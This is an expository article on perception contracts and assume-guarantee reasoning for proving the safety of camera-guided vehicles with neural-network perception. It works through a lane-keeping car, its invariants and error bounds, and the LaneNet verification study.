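# Perception contracts and assume-guarantee reasoning for systems with learned components

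## The control loop, the learned component and the rule for proving parts separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a system is safe without analysing all its parts together. An engineer proves that one part behaves safely if the rest of the system meets an assumption, then checks separately that the rest meets it. Computer scientists developed the method for concurrent programs around 1980. Since about 2018, researchers have applied it to cars, aircraft and robots that use a neural network to interpret camera images. In these systems, the assumption about the network is called a perception contract. It specifies which outputs the network may return for each true state of the vehicle.

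Engineers have long known how to prove properties of controllers and vehicle physics, but they can prove very little about a large network that processes photographs. It therefore helps to confine the network to one half of the proof and to state exactly what that half must establish.

### The loop in a lane-keeping car

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) describes the control loop of an electric vehicle that uses a camera to stay in its lane. At each short time step, the car has a state x, its true physical condition, which here consists of the front axle's position along the road (a) and across it (y), and the heading angle θ. Together, four functions compute the next state from the current one.

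- s is the camera, with some routine image processing. It turns the state x and the environment conditions e into an image p. Environment conditions are whatever changes the image without changing the state, such as light, weather, the road surface or the type of lane marking.
- h is the perception module, a neural network together with the ordinary code around it. It turns the image into a percept z, the few numbers that the controller needs. For this car they are the distance d from the lane centre and the difference ψ between the car's heading and the lane's. The correct value of the percept in the current state is the ground truth, and the output of h is an estimate of it.
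- g is the controller, a program that turns the estimate into an action u, here a steering angle.
- f is the dynamics, the physics of the vehicle, which turns the state and the action into the next state x′.

Composed, they give one equation:

x′ = f(x, g(h(s(x, e))))

The dynamics function is a textbook model of a vehicle with forward speed v, distance L between the axles and time step ΔT. For a steering angle δ, the position along the road becomes x′ = x + v·cos(θ + δ)·ΔT, the sideways position becomes y′ = y + v·sin(θ + δ)·ΔT, and the heading becomes θ′ = θ + (v/L)·sin(δ)·ΔT. The controller is the Stanley controller, a standard steering law that sets δ = ψ + arctan(K·d/v), where K is a tuning constant, and limits the result to the largest angle the wheels allow. For a given offset d, the correction gets smaller as speed increases.

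The other two functions are too long to write out on a page. The car's network, LaneNet, takes a 512 × 256 colour image and marks the pixels that belong to lane lines. Further code fits a curve through those pixels, converts the curve to a view from above and computes d and ψ from it.

The safety requirement is that the car must never leave its lane, from any permitted starting state and under any permitted environment conditions. On the simulated road, leaving the lane means |y| > 2.0 m.

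Because the loop is closed, an error in one estimate changes the steering, which changes the next state and therefore the next image. A network with a small average error on a fixed set of test photographs may still take the car out of its lane if the errors all push it the same way. But a single wild estimate lasts a fraction of a second, and a heavy car barely moves sideways in that time, so the system can be safe even though the network is sometimes wrong. Hsieh and colleagues expect an analysis of the whole system to benefit from this, whereas an analysis of the network alone would have trouble with every misread image.

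### Why the network resists verification

Ordinary verification proves that a component meets its specification. The network h has no formal specification, because nobody can state in terms of pixel values which images show a lane, let alone one whose centre lies 0.3 m to the left. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) treats this as an obstacle of principle, because without a formal specification linking images to ground truths, no one can formally prove that the network's estimates are good enough. The requirement on the whole car can be stated formally, since it concerns metres and lane lines.

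The size of the networks makes verification harder still. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, note that networks can have millions or even billions of parameters, while current verification tools handle only modest sizes and cover only part of the input space. Such a tool typically proves that the network's output stays the same within a small neighbourhood of one image, and the proof doesn't cover images outside it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, studied an aircraft that lands by camera and a racing drone, and they judge both perception pipelines to be well beyond what these tools can verify.

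Even a network small enough to verify would receive its images from s, and s depends on the environment e, including light, weather and paint, in ways that nobody has written down. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about s. Instead, they sample states and conditions, produce the images and record the estimates. Their conclusion is slightly too general, since *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several attempts to model a camera geometrically, though for a particular runway or a synthetic scene. For most systems, engineers have f and g as equations or code, and h and s only as a black box that they can run.

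### What engineers can prove under perfect perception

Most of the difficulty disappears under perfect perception, an idealisation in which the controller always receives the ground truth instead of h(s(x, e)). When a car is 0.30 m off centre, for example, its controller receives exactly 0.30 m. If m*(x) is the ground truth in state x, the loop becomes x′ = f(x, g(m*(x))), which contains no image and no e. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers usually design the controller under this assumption and only afterwards replace the ideal observer with the perception pipeline. Perfect perception is also a sensible first test, and Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues use it this way. If the system fails even with correct percepts, the fault is in the controller or its interaction with the dynamics, and a better network will not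 fix it.

A simplified car illustrates the two standard proof tools. Its only state is its offset d from the lane centre, in metres, and the controller removes half of the estimated offset at each step. With perfect perception, the next offset is d′ = ½d.

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step of the system can leave. If the simplified car always starts within 1.2 m of the centre, the set |d| ≤ 1.2 is an inductive invariant, because each step halves d and so keeps it in the set. By induction, this check of a single step proves that the car stays in the set for runs of any length. Since the set lies inside the lane, the car never leaves the lane.

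For the fuller car model with a heading, the set "inside the lane" is not invariant. If the car is at the edge and points outwards at a steeper angle than its wheels can turn back, θ + δ stays positive whatever the controller does, so y grows and the next state is outside the lane. A usable invariant has to restrict heading and position together. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a looser notion, the control invariant set, in which every state has some action that keeps the system inside. They separately assume that the controller picks such an action when it receives the ground truth.

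A Lyapunov function measures distance from the goal and decreases along every run, which proves that the system settles there. For the simplified car, |d| is a Lyapunov function, since it goes from 1.2 to 0.6 to 0.3 and so on. A Lyapunov function also supplies invariants, because its value only decreases and so no step leaves the set of states where that value is at or below a given level c.

Li, Ji and colleagues use a continuous-time version whose target is a region instead of a single point. Their function V is at most c inside the region and above c outside it. Outside the region, V must fall at a rate of at least W(x), where W is a continuous function that is zero only in the region. The simplified car shows why a region is the better goal when estimates contain errors. If the estimate may be off by 0.4 m, the car can be on the centre line, receive an estimate of 0.4 m and steer 0.2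 m away, which increases the measure. At any offset larger than 0.4 m, the measure falls at every step, so the car settles to within 0.4 m of the centre, and no tighter bound can be guaranteed.

The proof is about a model of the car and the road. Astorga and colleagues state explicitly that this model must allow everything the real environment can do. For example, a model that lets the car skid by up to some amount covers a wet road without describing the water. If the car skids more than that on ice, the proof no longer applies, however good the perception is.

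### The assume-guarantee rule

The notation for a conditional proof is a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩, where A is an assumption, M a component and P a property. The triple is true if, whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A, that system also satisfies P. With "true" in the first place the component gets no help, and ⟨true, M, P⟩ means that M satisfies P in any surroundings. If M₁ ‖ M₂ stands for two components running together, the basic rule is:

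if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩

In words, if M₁ satisfies P under the assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A, then the two together satisfy P.

*How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, in Nautilus, gives the example of an imprecise speedometer. Let M₁ be a driver who keeps the needle at least 5 mph below the limit, M₂ the speedometer, P the property that the car never exceeds the limit, and A the assumption that the needle is never more than 5 mph from the true speed. The first premise follows by arithmetic, since the true speed is at most the reading plus 5 and the reading is at most the limit minus 5. The second premise can be checked on a test bench, without a driver or a road. If the speedometer turns out to be off by 7 mph, the second premise fails and the rule no longer proves P, though the car may still keep to the limit if the driver happens to be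 slow or the needle reads high.

For vehicles that steer by camera, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues split the system into M₁, the controller and the dynamics, and M₂, the camera and the network. M₁ passes the true state to M₂, and M₂ passes back an estimate. For the simplified car, the assumption is that this estimate is never off by more than 0.4 m. The next offset d′ is half the current offset minus half the error, so from anywhere in |d| ≤ 1.2 it is at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 m in magnitude, and the old invariant still holds. This proves the first premise. The second premise, that the network's estimates from photographs satisfy the assumption, still faces every difficulty described earlier, but it requires only a bound of 0.4 m on the error rather than a theory of what lanes look like.

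A must be loose enough for a real network to meet and strict enough for the controller to be safe. If A requires every estimate to be exact, the first premise is just the proof under perfect perception, and no real network meets the second. If A allows any estimate, every network meets the second premise, but the first fails for a controller that relies on its estimates.

### Where the rule comes from

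The triple descends from the notation P {Q} R in Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). It means that if the precondition P holds before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will hold when Q finishes. For example, x ≥ 0 {x := x + 1} x ≥ 1 is true. Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) traces the origin of the field to Hoare's article and two earlier ones, by Alan Turing in 1949 and Robert Floyd in 1967.

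Hoare's notation suits a program that runs alone and then stops. A controller runs continuously while other components change its inputs. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy treated this case in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), for processes that exchange messages. In their specifications, a process's guarantee must hold through the next step as long as its assumption has held up to now. This one-step delay matters when two components depend on each other. If two components each copy the other's output instantly, each guarantees to output 0 provided the other does. Yet both can output 1 forever without violating either guarantee, so the guarantees don't prove that the outputs are 0. With the delay, and with both outputs starting at 0, induction proves that they stay at 0.

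The lane-keeping car needs this rule. An error bound of 0.4 m may hold only while the car is near its lane, since nobody has tested the network on images taken elsewhere, and the car stays near its lane only while the bound holds. But each estimate depends on the current state and affects only the next one. So a car that starts in the invariant gets an estimate within the bound, which keeps it in the invariant for the next estimate.

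In 1983, Cliff Jones introduced a similar pair of conditions for programs that share memory. The rely condition describes the interference a program can tolerate, and the guarantee condition describes the interference it may cause. Two years later, Amir Pnueli applied the idea in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually", and wrote the assumption before the component and the guarantee after it.

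The term "contract" became common in software largely through Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the Eiffel programming language, who set out "design by contract" in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The caller of a routine must ensure that the precondition holds, and may then rely on the postcondition. Hsieh and colleagues write their condition on the perception module in this form, as a C function with a precondition on the state and a postcondition on the estimate. They give it to CBMC, a checker for C programs, together with the code for g and f.

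Engineers of physical systems later formalized contracts as pairs of an assumption and a guarantee that they can compose, compare and divide. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool, PACTI, that performs the division. Given a contract for the whole system and one for the controller, it computes the contract that the perception component has to meet.

### The 2018 proposal

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed applying the rule to systems that contain deep networks. Their example is automatic emergency braking at a traffic light. M₁ is the braking system with the vehicle, and M₂ is a network that classifies camera images as red, yellow or green. The property P is that whenever the light is red, the speed reaches zero within 3 seconds (they leave out the distance to the light to keep the formula short).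 The contract for M₁ instead says that whenever the network's label is red, the speed reaches zero within 3 seconds. Model checkers, which explore all the reachable states of a model, can check this kind of claim. It remains to show that the network outputs the label "red" whenever the light is red.

They build the link from training data. A clustering algorithm groups training images that lie close together and share a correct label, and each group gets a centre c and a radius r. Reluplex, a solver that proves properties of small networks, then checks whether the network gives every image x within the radius the same label as the centre:

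|x − c| < r implies Label(x) = Label(c)

The regions that pass the check make up the contract for M₂. If M₁ and M₂ each satisfy their contract, and the two contracts together imply P, the whole system satisfies P.

The evidence for this was thin for camera images, where it mattered most. The three had tried the region-finding step on handwritten digits and on ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. For ACAS Xu they proved 177 regions safe, 125 against every wrong label and 52 against particular wrong labels. But ACAS Xu networks are small, with 300 hidden units and five input numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. They report no experiment for the traffic light, and by their count a camera with 1000 × 600 pixels can produce 256 to the power 1,800,000 different images.

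Coverage is the deeper problem, because a photograph of a red light that falls in none of the proved regions has no guarantee, and the two contracts together do not establish P for it. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018. They called the evidence conditional and wanted run-time guards that detect inputs outside the regions and trigger a fail-safe action. The formulas also leave out the assumption that every image close to a picture of a red light is itself a picture of a red light, which is needed because P is about the colour of a light in the world and the region contract is about distances between images. In the 2025 survey, which all three co-wrote, Mitra and colleagues judge that a contract of this kind is guaranteed to hold but may not be enough to prove the system safe.

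The trouble comes from starting with what the solver can prove about the network, which may not be what the controller requires. Later work mostly starts from the controller. In their 2023 work, Păsăreanu and colleagues analyse M₁ without the network and derive a condition that would keep the system safe. They concede that formally proving the second premise is infeasible, because the network is complex and there is no mathematical model of the camera and its surroundings. The 2018 paper had already allowed a team to test or simulate a component it cannot verify, though the guarantee for that component is then only empirical.

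## What a perception contract states

To apply the assume-guarantee rule to a car, an engineer has to state the assumption about perception mathematically. For the simplified car, the assumption was a single limit of 0.4 m on the error in any estimate of the offset. A perception contract can be more flexible by letting the allowed error vary with the car's position and the direction of the error.

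### A set of estimates for each state

Formally, a perception contract is a map M: X → 2^Z, where X is the set of states, Z is the set of all possible estimates, and 2^Z is the set of all subsets of Z. For each state x, M(x) contains the estimates that the perception module may return there. If d is the simplified car's true offset and z is the estimate, the 0.4 m rule is the contract M(d) = {z : |z − d| ≤ 0.4}. For example, M(1.2) contains the estimates from 0.8 to 1.6.

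A much looser contract also keeps this car safe. The controller removes half of the estimated offset, so the next offset is d − ½z. The car stays within 1.2 m of the centre exactly when z lies between 2d − 2.4 and 2d + 2.4. On the centre line, the estimate can be wrong by 2.4 m in either direction. At d = 1.2, any estimate from 0 to 4.8 m keeps the car inside the invariant, so the estimate may be 3.6 m too large but only 1.2 m too small.

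Astorga and colleagues write the contract instead as a predicate PC(gt, gte) that is true or false of each pair of a ground truth and an estimate. Any such predicate gives a map, since M(x) can be the set of all z for which PC(m*(x), z) is true. A map can't always be turned into a predicate, because two states may share a ground truth but differ in something the percept leaves out, such as speed. Astorga and colleagues call these quantities latent variables and require a permitted estimate to be safe for all their values. Suppose that at a higher speed the simplified car's controller removes 80% of the estimated offset instead of half. If the car is on the centre line and the estimate is 2 m, the slow car moves 1 m sideways and stays inside the invariant, while the fast car moves 1.6 m and leaves it. A map on full states can include this estimate for the slow car only, but a predicate on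 ground truths and estimates has to exclude it at both speeds.

The contracts their program learned for the lane-keeping car are of the second kind. One of them covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre line and points back towards it at an angle of 0.10 to 0.16 radians. Let ε be the error in the estimated distance (estimate minus truth) and η the error in the estimated heading. If ε + η is below 0.163, η need only be below 0.132. If ε + η is 0.163 or more, it must be below 0.415, and the estimated heading must satisfy a further inequality. (The program ignores units, so it adds metres to radians.) All these limits are one-sided. The distance d is negative to the left of the line, so a positive ε places the car closer to the line than it is, and the controller steers back too weakly. Negative values of ε have no limit, because they only make the car steer back harder. An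 estimate that places the car 3 m to the left of the line therefore satisfies the formula.

### Correctness and conformance

Two separate properties make a contract useful. Let I be an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe state, and let E be the set of environment conditions in which the car must work.

- Correctness: for every x in I and every z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) is in I.
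- Conformance: for every x in I and every e in E, the estimate h(s(x, e)) is in M(x).

These are the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule, with M as the assumption. A contract that allows every estimate makes conformance trivial, and an empty contract makes correctness trivial because it permits no estimates, so none can do harm. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) obtained empty sets of permitted estimates for some states near the lane centre.

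A solver can check only the contract's correctness. Astorga and colleagues give the constraint solver Gurobi a formula that combines the contract, the invariant and the controller, and Gurobi searches for a permitted estimate that breaks the invariant. Rounding and approximated trigonometric functions sometimes lead Gurobi to return false counterexamples. When it finds no true counterexample, Astorga and colleagues accept the contract but acknowledge that they have not strictly proved it correct.

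Papers differ on whether the definition of a perception contract includes both properties. Astorga and colleagues include only correctness and treat whether a network satisfies the contract as a separate question. Later papers by the same group at the University of Illinois include both. Among them are Li and colleagues' 2023 study of landing and drone racing, a paper by Miao and colleagues, and a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues that uses a Lyapunov function in place of the invariant.

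The choice of definition changes what a claim means. In Astorga and colleagues' sense, "We have computed a perception contract for this car" is a statement about the controller and the dynamics, and it would be true even of a predicate that no pair of state and estimate satisfies. In the stricter sense, it implies that the whole system is safe. The stricter definition is also hard to meet. In 2023 Li and colleagues required every estimate to lie in M(x), but their algorithm aimed for contracts that contain 90% of the estimates for the aircraft and 70% for the drone. Nautilus conflated correctness with conformance when it reported a numerical proof that the network's uncertainty stays within bounds. The group's papers prove correctness but offer only statistical evidence of conformance, as Mitra says in the same article.

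*Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses the term in the reverse direction, for a set constructed from the estimate that contains the ground truth with high probability. A later version of the paper, *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), renames this an inverse perception contract. Such a set is useful to a moving vehicle, which has the estimate but not the ground truth.

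### The soundness theorem

If I contains every starting state and no unsafe state, M is correct, and the perception module conforms to M, then the system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is by induction over time steps.

1. At time 0 the state x₀ is in I, because I contains every starting state.
2. Suppose that the state xₜ is in I. By conformance, the estimate zₜ = h(s(xₜ, e)) is in M(xₜ).
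3. By correctness, the next state f(xₜ, g(zₜ)) is in I.
4. So every state of the run is in I, and I contains no unsafe state.

The proof depends only on the set that contains the module's estimate, not on which estimate the module returns, so it covers a network whose errors all push the car the same way. Under the 0.4 m contract, a simplified car that starts 1.2 m from the centre and always underestimates its offset by the full 0.4 m moves to 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and then 0.45 m from the centre. The environment conditions can also change during a run. Hsieh and colleagues and Li and colleagues model a run with one fixed e, but M(x) doesn't depend on e, so the light may change at every step as long as it stays within E.

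The network has to conform to the contract only at states in I, so its output on images taken outside I, such as from a ditch, does not affect the proof. As before, the one-step delay keeps the argument from being circular, because the previous step establishes that xₜ is in I.

The 2023 definition by Li and colleagues can look circular, as they acknowledge. It uses no invariant and instead requires conformance on a set that contains every state the real system can reach, and finding such a set seems to require the safety analysis already. They answer that a very crude outer estimate of the reachable states is enough to start with, and that the contract can then prove a much stronger requirement. It is also enough to check conformance on a tighter set, the states that the system can reach when any estimate in M(x) may replace the network's. An engineer can compute an outer bound on this set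 from M, f and g without a camera, and the same induction then shows that the real system never leaves the set. Their 2025 paper requires conformance over the whole state space, which is simpler to state but harder to meet.

The region in which a team tests the network can easily be smaller than the one the theorem needs. Astorga and colleagues sampled training images with the car's distance d from the centre line within 1.2 m and its heading error ψ within 15°. Their invariant uses V = √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians. V starts at 1.23 or less and may increase from one step to the next only while it is below a threshold of at most 1, so |d| never exceeds 1.23 m and the car stays in its lane. But the invariant alone would also allow a heading error of 1.23 radians, about 70°. To apply the theorem, one would need either evidence about images taken at such angles or a separate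 proof that the car never turns that far.

### The premises

Astorga and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for an engineer who already has a safety proof under perfect perception. The controller and the environment take turns in it. The existing proof shows that the environment's moves preserve the invariant, and since these moves involve no estimate, the contract has to deal only with the controller's. With correctness built into the definition, three premises remain:

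1. The invariant holds under perfect perception and excludes every unsafe state.
2. The environment model can reproduce everything the real environment does.
3. In every reachable state, the estimate lies within the contract.

The first premise is the most familiar to control engineers, but a proof that is valid under perfect perception may leave no room for perception error. For example, the requirement might be that the car is never farther from the centre line than it was one step earlier. This becomes a condition on a single state if the state also records the previous position. With correct estimates, the simplified car satisfies the requirement. With an estimate z, a car at offset d > 0 satisfies it only if z is between 0 and 4d. When the car is 5 cm from the line, an estimate that places it 1 cm on the wrong side breaks the requirement. When the car is on the line, only an estimate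 of exactly 0 satisfies it.

Astorga and colleagues respond by relaxing the invariant close to the target, where it isn't needed for safety. The distance may grow as long as it stays below a threshold ρ. With ρ = 0.5 m, the simplified car 5 cm from the line can accept any estimate from −0.9 to 1.1 m. For the full car, they divided the positions and headings into 40 regions and counted those where every training image led to an estimate that preserved the invariant. There were 22 with the strict invariant and 30 with ρ = 1. The network and images were the same, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of invariant. Hsieh and colleagues found the same weakness around the lane centre and considered it harmless, because a centred, aligned car is in little danger.

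For the second premise, Astorga and colleagues define what it means for the model to cover the real environment. Each real state must have a counterpart in the model with the same percept, and each real starting state must have a counterpart among the model's starting states. Whenever the real environment changes state in response to an action, the model must be able to make a matching change. Nobody can prove this about a real road, because nobody has equations for one, so the premise rests on engineering judgement. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, who works with Mitra's group on landing aircraft, told Nautilus that most errors happen in things "that we think we know".

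This objection also applies to a car with perfect sensors, since any proof about a modelled vehicle needs the same premise. It is also easier to answer than it looks, because the model only has to be permissive, as in the example of the skidding car. Astorga and colleagues can allow any speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s instead of fixing it at 2.8 m/s. The contract then becomes smaller, because each estimate in it must be safe for more possible moves.

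The third premise is the weakest part of the method. Li and colleagues wrote in 2023 that real observers are unlikely to conform perfectly, and a single estimate outside the contract makes the premise false for that run. Even if nearly every estimate conforms, most runs can still include a violation. A car that takes 20 estimates a second makes 400 in 20 seconds. If each had a 0.99 probability of lying within the contract, independently of the others, all 400 would do so in only about 2% of runs. This calculation is only a rough guide because real errors are not independent, since one bad patch of road spoils many consecutive frames. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the share of conforming samples as the probability that the system is safe.

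Conformance is sufficient for safety but not necessary. An estimate outside M(x) may still keep the car in the invariant, because M is usually smaller than the largest correct contract. Even a car that leaves the invariant is not yet out of its lane. In thirty simulated landings, Li and colleagues found 98.6% of the estimates within the contract, and all thirty landings met the safety requirement. This is only evidence from simulation, because the theorem does not apply to runs with estimates outside the contract. Other methods depend on the same kind of condition. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a path together with a controller, using an error bound that varies with the state. It reports 100% safety in a small-scale racing task, against 93% for an earlier method, but its hard guarantee holds only if the learned bound exceeds the actual error.

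### Accuracy, error bounds, robustness and postconditions

A network that conforms to a contract can have a larger average error than one that doesn't. The loosest correct contract for the simplified car allows estimates from 2d − 2.4 to 2d + 2.4, so a network that is always wrong by 1 m conforms. A network that is exact in 999 of 1,000 test states but returns −0.5 m in the last, where the car is 1.2 m from the centre, has an average error under 2 mm. It doesn't conform, and its one mistake moves the car out to 1.45 m.

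A uniform error bound is a special case of a contract in which M(x) is the set of all z within a distance r of the ground truth, with the same r in every state. For the simplified car, the largest safe r is 1.2 m. The edge of the invariant sets this limit because an underestimate is most dangerous there. On the centre line, the car could tolerate twice as much error. Mitra and colleagues report that uniform bounds work in fairly stationary environments but become too restrictive as conditions vary more. One bad combination of position and light then determines r for every state, and that r may be larger than the controller can tolerate at the edge.

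Most network verification tools prove local robustness, which means that small pixel changes don't change the network's output much. A contract instead specifies which estimates are acceptable for each true value. A network that returns −0.5 m for every image close to a certain photograph is robust there, but if the true offset is 1.2 m, its estimate is dangerously wrong. Conversely, if the true offset is 0.5 m and changing a few pixels moves the estimate from 0.3 to 0.9 m, the network isn't robust, but both estimates are well within the loosest contract, which allows −1.4 to 3.4 m at that offset.

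A perception contract relates a module's output to the ground truth, which the module never receives, since its input is an image. A postcondition in ordinary software relates a routine's output to its input, so anyone who has both can check it. For a square root routine, they can square the output and compare it with the input. Astorga and colleagues compare the ground truth to a ghost variable, a quantity that a verifier adds to a program's specification and that the program never reads. In their program checks, the C function that stands for perception takes the true state as its input, so it replaces both the camera and the network and doesn't specify the network's behavior in terms of images. Mitra and colleagues conclude that network verification tools can't check a contract as it stands. A car on an ordinary road can't test its own estimates against M(x) either, because it doesn't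 know the true state x.

### Three lanes read as two

Astorga and colleagues give an example in which the contract excludes an estimate that is harmless when it occurs. A simulated car is in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. LaneNet detects only three lane lines and so reports a two-lane road. The car's software places the car in the left lane, and the controller holds the current heading when it should steer right. At low speed, the car moves so little in one time step that the invariant still holds. At higher speed, the same estimate from the same position leads the car to violate the invariant.

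The contract for this car is a predicate on the ground truth and the estimate, with speed as a latent variable, so the pair violates it at any speed. A test engineer who checked only whether the slow car stayed within its invariant would record a success and miss the fault that comparing the estimate with the contract would show.

Rejecting an estimate that did no harm makes sense because a slow, safe test drive can expose an error that would matter only in a fast one. The image depends on the road and on the car's position and heading, and hardly at all on its speed, so a car that passes the same spot faster will get nearly the same picture and probably the same two lanes. Astorga and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to a wet road, as long as the environment model allows for skidding.

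The caution is a drawback for a vehicle that never drives fast. Its network may fail to conform to a contract that covers speeds it will never reach, and the theorem then gives no guarantee, even though the vehicle may be safe. The engineer can narrow the speed range in the environment model and derive a looser contract, but must then ensure that the vehicle stays within that range.

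## Deriving the tolerable error from the safety requirement

Before running the network, an engineer can use the safety requirement, the controller and the car's dynamics to calculate how much perception error the car can tolerate. The result depends heavily on how the engineer states the requirement. Two requirements that both keep the car in its lane can allow very different errors at the same position.

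### The simplified car under three requirements

Take the simplified car at offset d, in metres, and let e be the error in the estimate. The controller receives d + e and removes half of it, so the next offset is

d′ = d − ½(d + e) = ½(d − e)

Suppose the requirement is that the offset never exceeds 1.2 m. The next offset meets this 1.2 m limit when |d − e| is at most 2.4. An error with the opposite sign to d does the most harm, because it makes the controller correct too little, and then |d − e| equals |d| + |e|. An error of either sign is therefore safe if

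|e| ≤ 2.4 − |d|

This gives a tolerable error of 2.4 m at the centre and 1.2 m at the edge. Astorga and colleagues describe the same pattern for the full car. An invariant about lane boundaries leaves more room for error when the car is mid-lane and aligned with the road than when it is at the edge.

Under the stricter no-growth rule, by which the offset never increases from one step to the next, |d| + |e| must be at most 2|d|, which gives

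|e| ≤ |d|

The car still tolerates an error of 1.2 m at the edge, where not growing and not exceeding 1.2 m are the same requirement. But the tolerance now shrinks towards the centre line, where it is zero.

With a threshold of 0.3 m, the relaxed rule of Astorga and colleagues lets the next offset be as large as |d| or 0.3 m, whichever is larger, so

|e| ≤ 2·max(|d|, 0.3) − |d|

This allows 0.6 m at the centre and 0.3 m at an offset of 0.3 m. Farther out it matches the no-growth rule.

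| Offset from the centre | 1.2 m limit | No-growth rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.4 m | 0 m | 0.6 m |
| 0.3 m | 2.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| 0.6 m | 1.8 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |

All three requirements keep a car that starts within 1.2 m of the centre within that distance. Under the limit alone, however, a single 2.4 m error can move a centred car all the way to the edge, while under the relaxed rule a centred car never gets more than 0.3 m from the line. A real network could also meet the relaxed rule. A network whose error never exceeds 0.3 m satisfies it everywhere, but can break the no-growth rule whenever the car is less than 0.3 m from the line. For any threshold ρ up to 1.2 m, the smallest error tolerance at any position is ρ, so an engineer who knows the network's largest error can set ρ to that value and accept that the car may drift up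 to ρ from the centre.

The car's tolerable error therefore depends on the choice of invariant, as does the shape of the contract. Miao and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining each contract for a particular invariant set.

### A ball of estimates in each cell

For the simplified car, a pair of inequalities describes the loosest contract. The lane-keeping car has sines, an arctangent and a steering limit, and Astorga and colleagues warn that the loosest contract for such a system may be impossible to express in any reasonable logical language. In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues settled for a simpler shape. They divide the states into cells, and in each cell Xᵢ they allow every estimate within a distance rᵢ of a centre:

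M(x) = {z : ‖z − (Aᵢ·m*(x) + bᵢ)‖ ≤ rᵢ}

Here m*(x) is the ground truth, Aᵢ is a matrix and bᵢ is a vector. They call M an approximate abstraction of perception because they can't guarantee that the network's estimates always fall inside it.

Hsieh and colleagues derive the centre of the ball from the network's estimates. They run the network on images taken from states in the cell, pair each estimate with its ground truth, and fit Aᵢ and bᵢ to the pairs by linear regression. LaneNet's average estimate differed from the truth by amounts that varied from cell to cell, so a ball centred on the truth would have excluded many of its usual estimates.

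The radius comes from the safety requirement. The solver Gurobi finds

r* = minimum of ‖z − (Aᵢ·m*(x) + bᵢ)‖

over all states x in Xᵢ and all estimates z, subject to

x′ = f(x, g(z)) and x′ not in I

The solver minimises the distance between the estimate and the centre of the ball over all pairs of a state and an estimate that would take the car out of the invariant I. Any ball with a smaller radius contains no unsafe estimate. Since Gurobi's answer is approximate, Hsieh and colleagues subtract the solver's bound on its error. If no unsafe estimate exists, the radius is infinite. If the centre itself is unsafe, no ball is safe and M is empty.

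Images affect only the centre, so a poor set of images can produce a contract that the network often violates, but it can't produce an incorrect one.

For the simplified car, consider the cell from 0.9 to 1.2 m with the 1.2 m limit, and suppose the regression shows that the network returns 90% of the true offset d on average. The ball is then centred on 0.9d. The nearest unsafe estimates are those below 2d − 2.4, at a distance of 2.4 − 1.1d from the centre. This distance is smallest at the outer end of the cell, so the radius for the whole cell is just under 1.08 m, although a car at 0.9 m could tolerate 1.41 m. Halving the cell would raise the radius to almost 1.25 m in the inner half. The ball also excludes some safe estimates because it extends equally far on both sides of its centre. At the 1.2 m edge, it runs from 0 to about 2.2 m, while the loosest contract runs from 0 to 4.8 m.

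For the lane-keeping car, the ball is a disc in the plane of d and ψ, so its radius mixes metres with radians. A radius of 0.1 permits an offset error of 10 cm or a heading error of almost 6°. Hsieh and colleagues note that other distance measures and rescaled axes would also work.

They chose this form partly so that people could read it. An engineer can say in one sentence that in a certain cell the network places the car 10% too close to the centre, and how much further error is safe. They concede that only a user study could show that the form helps anyone.

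### Checking the C code

A proof about the controller's formula may not hold for the program that implements it. For example, the Stanley formula divides K·d by the speed, which is undefined when the car is stopped, so the C code calls the library function atan2 instead. Hsieh and colleagues therefore repeat the check on the code with the model checker CBMC.

The program represents the contract as a C function that picks an arbitrary estimate from the ball for the current cell. CBMC searches for a state and a permitted estimate that together break the invariant after one pass through the loop. All the contracts for the lane-keeping car passed.

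### The LaneNet study

Hsieh and colleagues tested a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car, in the robot simulator Gazebo. It drove at 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h, in a lane 4 m wide, and the controller updated the steering every 0.1 s. The tests covered positions up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and headings up to 15° from the lane's direction. The researchers divided this range into grids of 8 × 5, 8 × 10 and 8 × 20 cells, so each cell spans 0.3 m of position and 6°, 3° or 1.5° of heading. They used at least 300 images per cell, from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, which is enough for a statistical estimate but not for a proof.

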